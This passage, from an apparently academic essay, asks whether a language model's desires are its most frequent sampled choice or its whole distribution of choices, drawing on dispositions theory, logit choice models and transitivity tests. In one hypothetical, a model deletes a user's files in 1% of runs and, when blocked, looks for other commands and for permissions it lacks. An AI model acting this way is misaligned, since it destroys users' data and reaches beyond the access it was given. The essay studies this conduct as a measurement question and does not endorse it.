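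Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, used such cases to argue against tying a disposition to a single conditional. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* sets out their alternative: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is one specific way C could come about. For fragility, M is breaking, C is being dropped, and the C-cases differ in the height of the fall and the hardness of the floor, for example.

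For the model, C is receiving the prompt, M is choosing the poem, and only the random draws vary. Vetter discusses a similar case, an object with a 99% chance of breaking however it falls. If each C-case is a type of fall, the object is not certain to break in any of them, so the proportion of C-cases in which it would break is zero. Yet the object is surely fragile. Vetter therefore recommends defining the cases so finely that each includes the outcome of the chance event. On that definition, the model chooses the poem in 40% of cases, and the other 60% need not prevent it from being disposed to write poems.

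Vetter discusses Manley and Wasserman's example of Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. If a third is enough for Fred to have this disposition, choosing an outcome in 40% of runs could be enough for the model to want it.

This example also counts against the modal view, because Fred's evenings are most often peaceful. If he can be disposed to do something he usually doesn't do, a disposition need not be toward the most frequent outcome. The model's 35% for the Python bug is more than a third, so by the same standard it is disposed to fix that bug too. Manley and Wasserman's account explains why exceptions don't rule out a disposition, but it doesn't single out the most frequent outcome.

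The defender can reply that dispositions come in degrees. One object is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. By the same measure, the model is more disposed to write the poem than to fix either bug. The prompt allows only one task, so it is natural to ask what the model wants most, and the most frequent outcome is a reasonable answer. It is also the best single prediction of the next run, though for this model it would be wrong 60% of the time.

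A second argument is that a model's most probable outcomes can be stable across samples. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) described a traveller to a model and asked it for the probability that each of 300 US airports was the traveller's destination. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a low temperature. Most of the variation was among unlikely destinations, while the likely ones settled within a few samples. The five most probable airports were the same in 36 of 74 pairs of samples. Chicago O'Hare stayed in the top five in all 15 shuffled orderings of the airport list, so its place there was not just an effect of its position in the prompt.

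However, Huang and colleagues were testing whether such distributions could stand in for people's survey answers. The preferences belong to an imagined traveller, and the model itself may not have wanted to send anyone to Chicago. The model also wrote down a whole distribution in each sample, which contains much more information than a single choice. If each run had named only one airport, it would probably have taken more runs to identify the top one.

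In the same study, even the most probable airport had a probability of only about 17% in the two larger Llama models. The two models agreed on the most probable airport for only 30% of the travellers. This disagreement suggests that the top outcome reflects something about the particular model as well as the prompt, which a defender of the view might count in its favour. But repeated sampling can only make us more certain of the 17% figure. It doesn't make the model any more inclined to choose that airport.

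### The most frequent outcome depends on the grouping

The poem is the most frequent choice among the three tasks, but code is more frequent if we group the two bugs together. The modal view therefore seems to imply, from the same runs, both that the model wants to write the poem and that it wants to work on code. Splitting an option can also change the winner. If the prompt offered a sonnet and a limerick instead of a poem, and the 40 poem runs divided evenly between them, the Python bug would win with 35.

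Wang and colleagues point out that self-consistency only works when the final answers come from a fixed set. In mathematics, it is easy to tell that "2" and "two" are the same answer. It is less clear whether fixing a Python bug and fixing a Rust bug are two choices or two ways of making one choice.

A defender could accept both results without contradiction. Someone who orders steak on 40% of her visits to a restaurant, cod on 35% and sole on 25% orders steak more often than any other dish, and also orders fish more often than meat. But if the waiter has to bring her something without asking, the first fact is a reason to bring steak and the second is a reason to bring fish, and the modal view gives him no way to decide between them.

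A better reply is to use the model's behaviour to decide which options to count together. The experimenter could delete the Rust bug from the list and run the model again. If the 25 runs that used to choose Rust now choose Python, Python will beat the poem by 60% to 40%. This would suggest that the model treats the bugs as substitutes, so it makes sense to count them together. If the 25 runs instead divide between the poem and Python in proportion to their old shares, the poem will win by about 53% to 47%, which is a reason to count the bugs separately.

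This reply lets an experimenter discover the correct grouping, but it changes the view. If the bugs turn out to be substitutes, the defender would say that the model wants to work on code, even though the poem was the most frequent outcome on the original list. The desire would be the most frequent outcome only after the outcomes are grouped correctly, and the correct grouping depends on how the model chooses from other lists.

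Ranked voting is another way to deal with the problem. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model rank the possible answers in each run, then combines the rankings by several methods. One is instant-runoff voting, which removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next option on each ballot. This would keep the sonnet and the limerick from splitting the vote, provided that the runs choosing one ranked the other second. In the three-way vote, Rust is removed first, and if all 25 of its runs ranked Python second, Python wins by 60 to 40. But only 35% of the runs chose the Python bug, so anyone who accepts that result has given up the view that the desire is the most frequent outcome. A ranking is also something the model states, in response to a different prompt from the one that asks for a choice.

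### A narrow lead counts as much as a wide one

Suppose one model chooses code over the poem in 51% of runs, and another does so in 99%. On the modal view, both want to work on code, with no further difference between them. This seems wrong, because the first model chooses the poem almost as often as code.

With enough runs, voting hides the difference between the two models. For the model that picks code in 51% of runs, a vote over 101 runs picks code only about 58% of the time, but a vote over 10,001 runs does so about 98% of the time. The larger vote is almost as dependable as a single run of the other model, so someone who saw only the outcomes could not tell that the first model barely leans towards code.

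A narrow majority is also fragile, given how much slight changes of wording affected the preferences Blumer and colleagues measured. A shift of two percentage points would reverse the 51% majority but make little difference to the 99% one. A desire that is supposed to explain what a model does in many situations should not reverse when the experimenter rewords a sentence.

The defender could answer that the model wants the most frequent outcome, and that the outcome's share of the runs measures how strongly the model wants it. This natural addition handles the two models well. But the defender then concedes that the most frequent outcome alone leaves out the strength of the desire, and that one has to look at the probabilities to find it.

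Another answer is to count an outcome as a desire only if it reaches a minimum share of runs, such as one half or nine tenths. Statisticians already distinguish a majority from a lead. *CITE* tests whether an answer is more probable than every rival, and contrasts this with an earlier method that certifies a stronger condition, closer to a majority. With a threshold of one half, the poem's 40% would not be enough, so a defender who adopts it has to say that the model wants none of the three tasks in particular. That is reasonable when the runs split 40, 35 and 25. But the result would still depend on how outcomes are grouped, since the two coding tasks together would pass with 60%.

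### Rare outcomes

Suppose a model has access to a user's files, and on a certain prompt it tidies them in 99% of runs and deletes them in 1%. The modal outcome is tidying. If 100 people each run the prompt once, the probability that at least one loses their files is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A vote over 101 runs would almost never choose deletion, so the voting system would be much safer than the model, but the result of the vote would not show that single runs sometimes delete files.

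Philosophers accept that a thing can have a disposition it rarely manifests. Vetter notes that if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation at all, a fragile glass may break in less than 1% of the situations it could be in, because in most of them it is safely in a cupboard. The comparison with the model is imperfect, because the glass breaks rarely as a result of rarely being dropped, while the model with the files has already received the prompt that sometimes leads to deletion. Fred is closer to the model, since his evenings are all of the relevant kind and most of them pass peacefully.

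The defender's best reply is that someone can be disposed to do something without wanting to do it, like the woman with a stutter. The 1% of runs that delete the files may also be slips, in which an unlucky token early in the chain leads to a command that serves none of the model's aims. The modal view is about desires, so it doesn't have to explain slips, which are an engineering problem.

Many rare outcomes may well be slips, but a low frequency does not make an outcome a slip. Whether it is one depends on what the model does in those runs. To test this, the experimenter could make the delete command fail. If the model reads the error message and goes back to tidying, a slip is the more likely explanation. If it looks for another command that would remove the files, and then for a way to get the permissions it lacks, it is trying different means to the same end, which is the sign of a desire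 on the belief-relative version of the theory. A 1% outcome could pass this test, and a 40% outcome could fail a similar one if, say, the model gave up the poem as soon as the experimenter moved it down the list.

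## The view that the desire is the whole distribution of outcomes

The modal view has trouble with narrow leads and rare outcomes because it counts only the most common outcome, whereas the distributional view counts them all. On the distributional view, a desire is a graded disposition that shows itself only with a certain probability. An unstable atom is disposed to decay, though it may last another century, and physicists measure the strength of that disposition by the probability of decay in a given time. Likewise, the model with three tasks is disposed to do each of them, and the strength of each disposition is the share of runs in which the model chooses that task, which is 40% for the poem, 35% for the Python bug and 25% for the Rust bug.

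On this view, a model that picks code in 51% of runs differs from one that picks it in 99%. Grouping the two bugs together also causes no contradiction, because 40/35/25 and 40/60 describe the same distribution at different levels of detail.

### Turning frequencies into strengths

The usual rule for reading strengths off frequencies is the logit model:

P(a) = exp(u_a/s) / Σ_b exp(u_b/s)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and u_a is its utility, a number for how strongly the chooser favours it. The sum runs over all the options, and s is the amount of noise in the choice. For two options, the rule simplifies to

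ln(P(a)/P(b)) = (u_a − u_b)/s

If a model picks code over the poem in 60% of runs, the left side is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the utility of code is higher than the poem's by 0.41 units of noise. The gap is 0.04 for a model that picks code in 51% of runs and 4.6 for one that picks it in 99%, more than a hundred times as large.

The noise is a separate random error that the chooser adds to each option's utility before taking the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the resulting shares match the logit formula exactly. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units, so the errors often reverse a gap of 0.41.

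Researchers developed these ideas to study people, who also choose inconsistently. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) traces the behavioural measurement of preferences to a 1931 experiment by Thurstone. It adds that economists usually credit Mosteller and Nogee (1951) with observing that such measurements are noisy. The general logit rule is often named after Luce, who published it in 1959, and its two-option form after Bradley and Terry. McFadden made the logit rule a standard tool of economics in the 1970s.

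Under this rule, the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on their own utilities, so adding or removing a third option should leave it unchanged. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If deleting the Rust bug moved all its runs to the Python bug, no single set of utilities would fit both lists. The rule also predicts that listing the Python bug twice would raise its total share from 35% to 52%, which is hard to believe of any model that detects the duplicate.

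### Portfolio choices in a single token

Researchers have to infer people's utilities from the choices people make. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that for some choices, researchers can read a language model's utilities directly. Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it calculates a score for each, called a logit. The standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities is the logit rule above, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the noise s. So if a model answers with a single token, such as "A" or "B", its choice fits the theory of noisy utility exactly.

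This equivalence is mathematical, so it would hold even for a model that chose by a silly rule. Experiments are needed to tell whether the scores behave like the utilities of a sensible chooser when the menu changes. Buchanan and Foster ran such tests on twelve models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven models with public weights. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and asked which one the model preferred. They read the scores from a single pass for the models with public weights, and mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers for the others.

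They tested six requirements:

- Completeness: the model answers with one of the labels on offer.
- Reflexivity: if both labels describe the same portfolio, they get equal probability.
- Monotonicity: a portfolio with a higher return and less risk gets the higher probability.
- Transitivity: if the model favours A over B and B over C, it favours A over C.
- Continuity: as one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through a point of indifference.
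- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged.

Every model got a perfect score for monotonicity and continuity. Transitivity scores were also high, and the lowest was 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Reflexivity scores were often close to zero, meaning that a model given two identical portfolios nearly always picked the same label. Scores for irrelevant alternatives ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. On a single menu, a score of 0.122 would mean that adding a plainly worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

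Buchanan and Foster also fitted a simple utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − βR

Here μ is the expected return in percent, β measures aversion to risk, and R is the average squared return, which grows with risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, and the largest β was almost four times the smallest.

The models ranked portfolios consistently, which is encouraging for the distributional view. But an irrelevant third option could greatly change how strongly they appeared to favour one portfolio over another, and the view relies on the strength of preferences as well as their order. The experiment also covered only investments and one-token answers, so it doesn't show that the scores would hold up for poems and bugs, or after a long chain of reasoning.

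### Which distribution

The distribution of choices depends on the prompt and setting, so a defender of this view has to say which prompt and setting reveal the desire. Wording alone can matter a lot. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a more compact format, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Most of the other models changed much less.

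Temperature also affects the distribution of outcomes. When a model picks between code and the poem with a single token, changing the temperature affects only the noise, and the difference between the two options' scores stays the same. If code has a 60% chance at temperature 1, that difference is 0.41 at any temperature.

When the choice comes after a chain of thought, changing the temperature can reverse which option the model chooses more often. Suppose that one opening token has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the poem, while six others have a probability of 0.1 each and always lead to code. At temperature 1, the model again chooses code 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely opening more probable, so at a low enough temperature the model chooses the poem more often.

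| Temperature | Code, one-token choice | Code, choice after a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 27% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% |

In a real chain, later draws could add to this effect or undo it.

On one view, a user who lowers the temperature changes what the model wants. In an action-based theory, what a thing wants depends on what it is disposed to do, and a language model does nothing until a program samples tokens from it. The model and the program together are disposed to write code at temperature 1 and the poem at temperature 0.5. Similarly, freezing a rubber ball makes it liable to shatter, and we naturally say that the ball has become fragile. The drawback of this view is that one model has as many sets of desires as the program has settings.

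The other answer is no, because the desire belongs to the model's weights and temperature only affects how reliably choices reveal it. This works well for one-token choices, where multiplying the temperature by the log of the odds gives 0.41 at every temperature. In the example with the chain, however, the same calculation gives about −0.49 at temperature 0.5, 0.41 at temperature 1 and 2.2 at temperature 2, so no single gap in utility accounts for all three distributions.

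A defender of this second answer could say that the desire is the whole family of distributions, one for each temperature. The weights do fix that family, but it doesn't settle how strongly the model wants to write code, or even whether it prefers code to the poem. Buchanan and Foster take temperature 1 as the standard, which is a reasonable convention for measurement because the program then uses the model's probabilities unaltered. But it would be a poor guide to a model that people run at 0.5. For reasoning models, then, a strength of desire seems to exist only relative to a setting.

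Some programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, a method called top-p sampling. If a model made its choice with a single token, and the token for deleting a user's files had a 1% chance, a program that kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, would never select it. On the distributional view, the program would have either removed a weak desire or hidden one.

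### What reasoning does to the distribution

Letting a model reason before it chooses can change its choice distribution more than temperature does. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* with tests of social bias. In their forced comparisons, a model had to pick one of two options, such as a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence, when nothing in the prompt made either one correct. They ran each prompt 25 times and used both orders of the options. One version told the model to reason step by step, and another made it answer immediately.

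Their measure, the parity gap, is the share of answers favouring one side minus the share favouring the other. On StereoSet, a set of sentence pairs about gender, the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 0.00 without reasoning (an even split) and 0.65 with it (roughly 82% against 18%). For a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, the gap rose from 0.21 to 0.63. Most of the ten main models showed the same pattern on most of the tests, though in a few cases the gap hardly changed.

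Marcuzzi and colleagues also tried 54 versions of the prompt on some of the models, varying the wording and the order of its parts. The gap varied less between versions when the models reasoned. Many of these tests measure something closer to belief than desire, such as who the model thinks probably made a toxic remark, and a model can name a man without wanting anything to be true of men. This weakens the argument a defender of the distributional view might make, that the smaller variation is a sign of reasoning bringing out a stable desire.

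Buchanan and Foster found a similar sharpening in a small test with four models. When asked to explain their reasoning before choosing, all four responded more strongly to differences between portfolios, while aversion to risk fell in two and rose in the other two. All four also became more biased towards one position on the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias went from the equivalent of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios 54% of the time to choosing it 93% of the time. So a choice that becomes steadier with reasoning may only have become more dependent on the order of the list.

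Another way to test whether reasoning reveals a stable preference is to check whether it makes choices more coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders" of seven statements. The middle statement described an outcome, and the others weakened or strengthened the feature that made it attractive. The models compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of the outcome to that alternative. Ajayi and colleagues therefore counted how often the share of wins rose or held steady at every step up a ladder.

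Turning on thinking raised this figure from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super improved by a few points, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Reasoning usually made the choices more coherent, but the best result was only 80.1%.

Two details of the method limit what we can infer from these figures about the strength of a desire. The measure counts a flat line as a success, so a model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome passes. This may explain part of the gain, because the share of comparisons with a reliable trend fell in all three GPT-5.4 models when they reasoned. Ajayi and colleagues also ran every trial at temperature 0. At that setting, a one-token choice is the same every time whether the gap in utility is 0.04 or 4.6, so a win rate near 100% is not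 evidence of a strong desire.

The values a model appears to hold can also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. In the short version, the model only picked an action, and Nair and Wang used its choices to infer how much weight it gave each of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it found most fitting, and they inferred the weights from the order. The two sets of weights were only weakly correlated. Weights from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with those from answers with 5.

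Some of this mismatch could come from the method. Picking an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and GPT-4o labeled the values each argument expressed. A model might also put its most persuasive argument first rather than the one that reflects its strongest value. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the weights from short answers as the model's values in general.

A defender could say that the distribution after reasoning is the model's real desire, since people often treat a considered choice as a better guide to what someone wants than a snap answer. But an action-based theory gives no obvious reason to prefer that distribution. A model is disposed to act on it if it usually reasons before answering, and on the distribution without reasoning if it usually answers at once. The model's desire would therefore depend on whether it usually reasons first, just as it would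 depend on the temperature setting.

### Strength and noise

Critics can also object that a frequency depends on noise as well as on the strength of the desire. In the logit model, choice shares depend only on the utility gap divided by the noise, so a gap of 0.41 with one unit of noise gives the same 60/40 split as a gap of 4.1 with ten units.

Buchanan and Foster estimated the scale that converts utility into a model's scores at 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.482 for Gemma 4. If one portfolio beats another by the equivalent of ten percentage points of return, Llama picks it about 60% of the time and Gemma almost always does. These choices could mean that Gemma wants the better portfolio nearly forty times as much, but they also fit Llama being much worse at turning the same desire into a choice.

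An even split is especially hard to interpret. A model that picks code and the poem equally often may be indifferent between them, or it may be in conflict, with strong reasons on both sides. It may draw one of two opposed orderings on each run, or have a clear preference that it carries out badly. A model that always picks the first option will also split 50/50 if the experimenter swaps the order in half the runs. In the portfolio study, position alone decided none of the choices where one portfolio was plainly better, 14% of those where higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of those where the two were about equally good for the model.

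Asking the model whether it is indifferent doesn't help much. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at answers in which models said they were choosing at random. On StereoSet, these answers favoured the same side after the options were swapped in 59% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, whereas true randomness would give about 50%.

Economists face the same problem with people. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared two ways of finding out whether someone prefers a safe lottery to a risky one: letting her choose, and asking her what amount would make the two lotteries equally good. The two methods often give different shares of people who prefer the safe lottery, and many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences.

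O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because the methods may differ in noise. A person with one stable preference could favour the safe lottery 60% of the time by one method and 90% by the other, but on their basic assumptions she could not favour it more than 50% of the time by one method and less than 50% by the other. They reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and found that, even under strong assumptions about the noise, only about 20% had results reliably inconsistent with stable preferences.

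Their more detailed data gave less support to the view that preferences are stable. When they linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations and assumed normally distributed noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups. They caution that a rejection may mean only that an assumption about noise or about differences between people is wrong.

A defender of the distributional view can use this work to explain why the share of runs ending in each choice changes with wording or reasoning while the model's desire stays the same. However, if the same desire can produce a 60% share in one condition and a 90% share in another, it can't be identical to either distribution. The desire would instead be the utility gap, with the distribution as evidence about it, which is a reasonable theory but gives up the claim that the desire is the distribution.

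An experimenter can remove the sampling noise from a model's one-token choices because she knows the temperature. The result still contains errors. For example, a model's scores may strongly favour label A over label B when the two portfolios are identical, but nobody would say that the model wants the portfolio called A more. When the model chooses after a long chain of reasoning, she can't remove even the sampling noise this way, as the example with the seven openings showed.

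The view does better with relative strengths within one model. If the noise is the same for all three tasks, the poem's lead over Rust is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 units, and its lead over Python is ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13. The first lead is about 3.5 times the second, whatever the size of a unit. Buchanan and Foster's measure of risk aversion is also a ratio, so they can compare it between models whose scales differ greatly. If the logit model fits, then, frequencies may show which of a model's preferences are stronger, but not how strong any of them is in absolute terms.

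### What would satisfy a distribution

A desire is satisfied if its content comes true. Someone who wants to write a poem gets what she wants if she writes one. Stalnaker's definition of desiring that P also requires a content to put in place of P. A distribution of 40, 35 and 25 cannot come true in a run, because every run ends in exactly one task. If the distribution is the desire, it is unclear what would satisfy it.

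One reply is that the model wants the mixture itself, as a cook might want to serve fish on some days and meat on others. The model would then want about 40% of runs to end in a poem. But someone who wants a mixture tends to correct it when it goes wrong. An experimenter could test for this by telling the model that its last fifty runs all ended in a poem. If it wants the mixture, it should now choose the bugs more often. If the poem's share stays at 40%, the mixture is a pattern in the model's choices and not something it is trying to bring about.

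A better reply is that the model has three desires, one for each task, and the distribution gives only their strengths. Each is then an ordinary desire to do one task, and a run in which the model writes the poem satisfies one desire and leaves the other two unsatisfied. People, too, can often have only one of several things they want. If this reply is right, "the desire is the whole distribution" is a loose way of saying that the distribution describes several desires together.

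This version probably attributes too many desires to the model. If a model deletes a user's files in 1% of runs, the view implies that it has a weak desire to delete them, even if those runs are slips. A defender can reply that an outcome counts only if the model tries different means to reach it. Frequencies would then measure the strength of desires that we have already identified from other evidence.

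The frequencies also can't show whether the model wants any of the tasks. In the logit model, adding 10 to every utility leaves the shares unchanged, because they depend only on how the options compare. Someone who has to choose between cleaning the oven, the gutters and the drains may split her choices 40, 35 and 25 while wanting to do none of them. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" to ambiguous questions from a bias test called BBQ, their ten main models chose it between 80.5% and 99.7% of the time, although they had picked a side without that option. An experimenter could add "none of these" to the list of tasks. If the model then chose it in 90% of runs, the original shares would only describe what the model does when it has to pick a task.

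## Tests of whether varied choices come from one ordering, several or none

If a model chooses to write a poem in 40% of its runs and chooses two other tasks in 35% and 25%, it may have one ranking of the tasks that it follows unreliably, several rankings that it switches between from run to run, or no ranking at all. If it has one ranking, the poem's lead reflects a preference, and the frequencies can help to measure it. If it has several, the lead may only mean that rankings with the poem on top come up most often.

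Repeated choices between the same two options can't show whether a model has one ordering, several or none. If it picks code over the poem in 60% of runs, it could prefer code and sometimes make mistakes, or it could rank code higher in 60% of runs and the poem higher in the rest. Choices between pairs drawn from three or more options are more informative. Let p(x,y) be the probability that the model picks x when offered x and y. Three tasks give three probabilities, and each explanation limits which combinations of values are possible.

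### One ordering with random errors

A single noisy ordering works as in the logit model, with a fixed score for each option and a fresh random error at every choice. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the probability that x beats y depends only on the gap between their scores, and it never falls as the gap grows. Now suppose the poem scores at least as high as the Python bug, which scores at least as high as the Rust bug. The gap between the poem and Rust is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either of them. The choices must therefore meet a condition known as strong stochastic transitivity:

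if p(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and p(y,z) ≥ 1/2, then p(x,z) ≥ max(p(x,y), p(y,z))

For example, if a model picks the poem over Python in 60% of runs and Python over Rust in 60%, it must pick the poem over Rust in at least 60%. The logit model predicts about 69%.

A model with several rankings can break this condition. Suppose half of its chains focus on usefulness, and in those runs it ranks Python first, Rust second and the poem last. The other half focus on the pleasure of writing, and in those runs it ranks the poem first, Python second and Rust last. The model then picks the poem over Python half the time. If its choices came from a single noisy ordering, the two tasks would have equal scores, and the model should pick each of them over Rust equally often. But it picks Python over Rust in every run, and the poem over Rust in only half.

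### Consistent rankings that add up to a cycle

A mixture of orderings has a limit of its own. Take any ranking of x, y and z. Count 1 if x is above y, add 1 if y is above z, and subtract 1 if x is above z. For all six possible rankings the result is 0 or 1, so the average over any mixture of them can't be more than 1:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

This is the triangle condition, and it must hold whichever options x, y and z stand for. With up to five options, any set of choice probabilities that meets it fits some mixture of orderings. With six or more, the probabilities must meet further conditions to fit one.

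A mixture of rankings can meet the triangle condition and still look irrational, because its majority choices can form a cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. For example, a model might rank the poem (A), the Python bug (B) and the Rust bug (C) in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each in a third of runs. It then picks A over B in two thirds of runs, because A is above B in ABC and CAB. It also picks B over C in two thirds and C over A in two thirds. These majority choices form a cycle, although every run follows a consistent ranking. Since p(A,C) is 1/3, the triangle sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just meets the condition. Strong stochastic transitivity would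 require p(A,C) to be at least 2/3.

A cycle like this is awkward for the modal view, which takes the more frequent choice to reveal what the model wants more. On that view, the model wants the poem more than the Python bug, the Python bug more than the Rust bug, and the Rust bug more than the poem, so there is no task it wants most. The distributional view handles the cycle better, because its defenders can say that the model's desires vary across three equally weighted rankings. But they can no longer derive the choices from a single strength of desire for each task.

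Researchers also use a looser test. A set of choices passes if the options can be ranked so that, in every pair, the higher-ranked option is chosen at least half the time. The error rate can vary freely from pair to pair. A stricter version raises the threshold from 1/2 to 9/10. The table applies the conditions to four invented patterns of choices.

| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | One ordering, independent errors | One ordering, 1/2 threshold | Mixture of orderings |
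|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | fits | fits | fits |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no | no | fits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no | fits | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no |

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the pattern 1, 1, 0.5, in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time. No mixture of rankings can produce this pattern, because the first two results require every ranking in the mixture to be ABC, and then A would always beat C. The pattern still passes a test with a 1/2 threshold, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

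Any pattern of choices that fits one ordering with independent errors also fits a mixture of orderings, because each set of errors, added to the options' scores, puts the options in some order. A set of choices that breaks the triangle condition therefore rules out both explanations.

Psychologists developed these tests for people. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, re-examined Amos Tversky's 1969 evidence that people choose in cycles and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence that they do. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter used both the mixture test and the 1/2 threshold to reclassify the participants in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study by Kalenscher and colleagues. A person can change her mind often without breaking the triangle condition, as *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display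 unstable but transitive preferences* reports of people with an injury to part of the frontal lobe.

### A test on seven models

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b, which reason before they answer. They used four sets of 50 items. In three sets, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In the fourth, taken from the Moral Machine experiment, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each set repeatedly, under four wordings of the prompt and with the items in both orders.

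To test for a single ordering, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by its average share of wins against the others. They then fitted a curve that predicted each pair's result from the difference in scores, assuming only that a larger difference never lowers the chance of winning. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones did. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

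The result also held when Chawla and colleagues used only runs with the same wording and the same order of items, so differences between prompts do not explain it. It does not depend on the logit formula either, because the curve could take any rising shape. The analysis relies on an item's share of wins being a good stand-in for its underlying score, an assumption they justify for scores that are not too spread out.

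They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, which they call components:

p(i,j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) L(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

Here π_k is the probability that the model uses component k for a given choice, and θ_ik is the score of item i in that component. The function L(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the two-option logit rule. With probability α_k, the model instead picks either option with equal probability, which allows for runs whose output describes the choice as random.

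Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k). Two equally weighted components give 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. On the Moral Machine task, this number was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.86 for gpt-oss-20b and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B.

Human answers to the same dilemmas gave 2.57, but more than one ordering is expected there because the answers came from many people. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals as people to spare. Another, with 26%, ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single component resembles the largest human one. Gemma 3 12B has about two components, both hard to interpret. One, for example, ranks a pregnant woman high but a child in a stroller low.

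### What a component might be

The figure of 4.89 does not show that DeepSeek-R1 has five rankings. The fit allowed at most five components, and when Chawla and colleagues tried the method on simulated choices, it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, especially for those with little weight.

Despite its figure of 1.00, Gemma 4 31B failed the test for a single ordering on the Moral Machine task, as the other models did. Adding a second ordering did not improve the mixture fit enough to justify including it, so the violations may come from something other than a mixture of a few orderings.

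Prediction provides better evidence for the mixture. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the missing results. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the isotopes. On the jokes, the fit found more than one component for five of the seven models, but the mixture predicted little or no better than a single ordering, so the extra components are weak evidence of extra rankings.

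The factual tasks show that a component need not be a desire. Four of the seven models had several components for city populations, which have only one correct ranking. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but it ranks third, almost level with New York, in two of DeepSeek-R1's components, which have a combined weight of 41%. It ranks 41st in the component with the most weight. DeepSeek-R1 presumably doesn't want Denver to be large in some runs and small in others. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and speak of plural values only in the moral and aesthetic tasks.

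That division seems too neat, because a choice about whom to sacrifice can also depend on beliefs, such as whether a pedestrian was crossing legally or how many years an old woman has left. A model that only wants to help could also produce two orderings of the tasks if it judges the Python bug urgent in some runs but not in others. In that case, stating in the prompt whether the bug is urgent should merge the two orderings into one.

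Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors can look like several orderings. For instance, a passing thought about how useful code is could raise the scores of both bugs at once. This is hard to tell apart from drawing a ranking with both bugs at the top, and the two descriptions may differ little for a theory of desire.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

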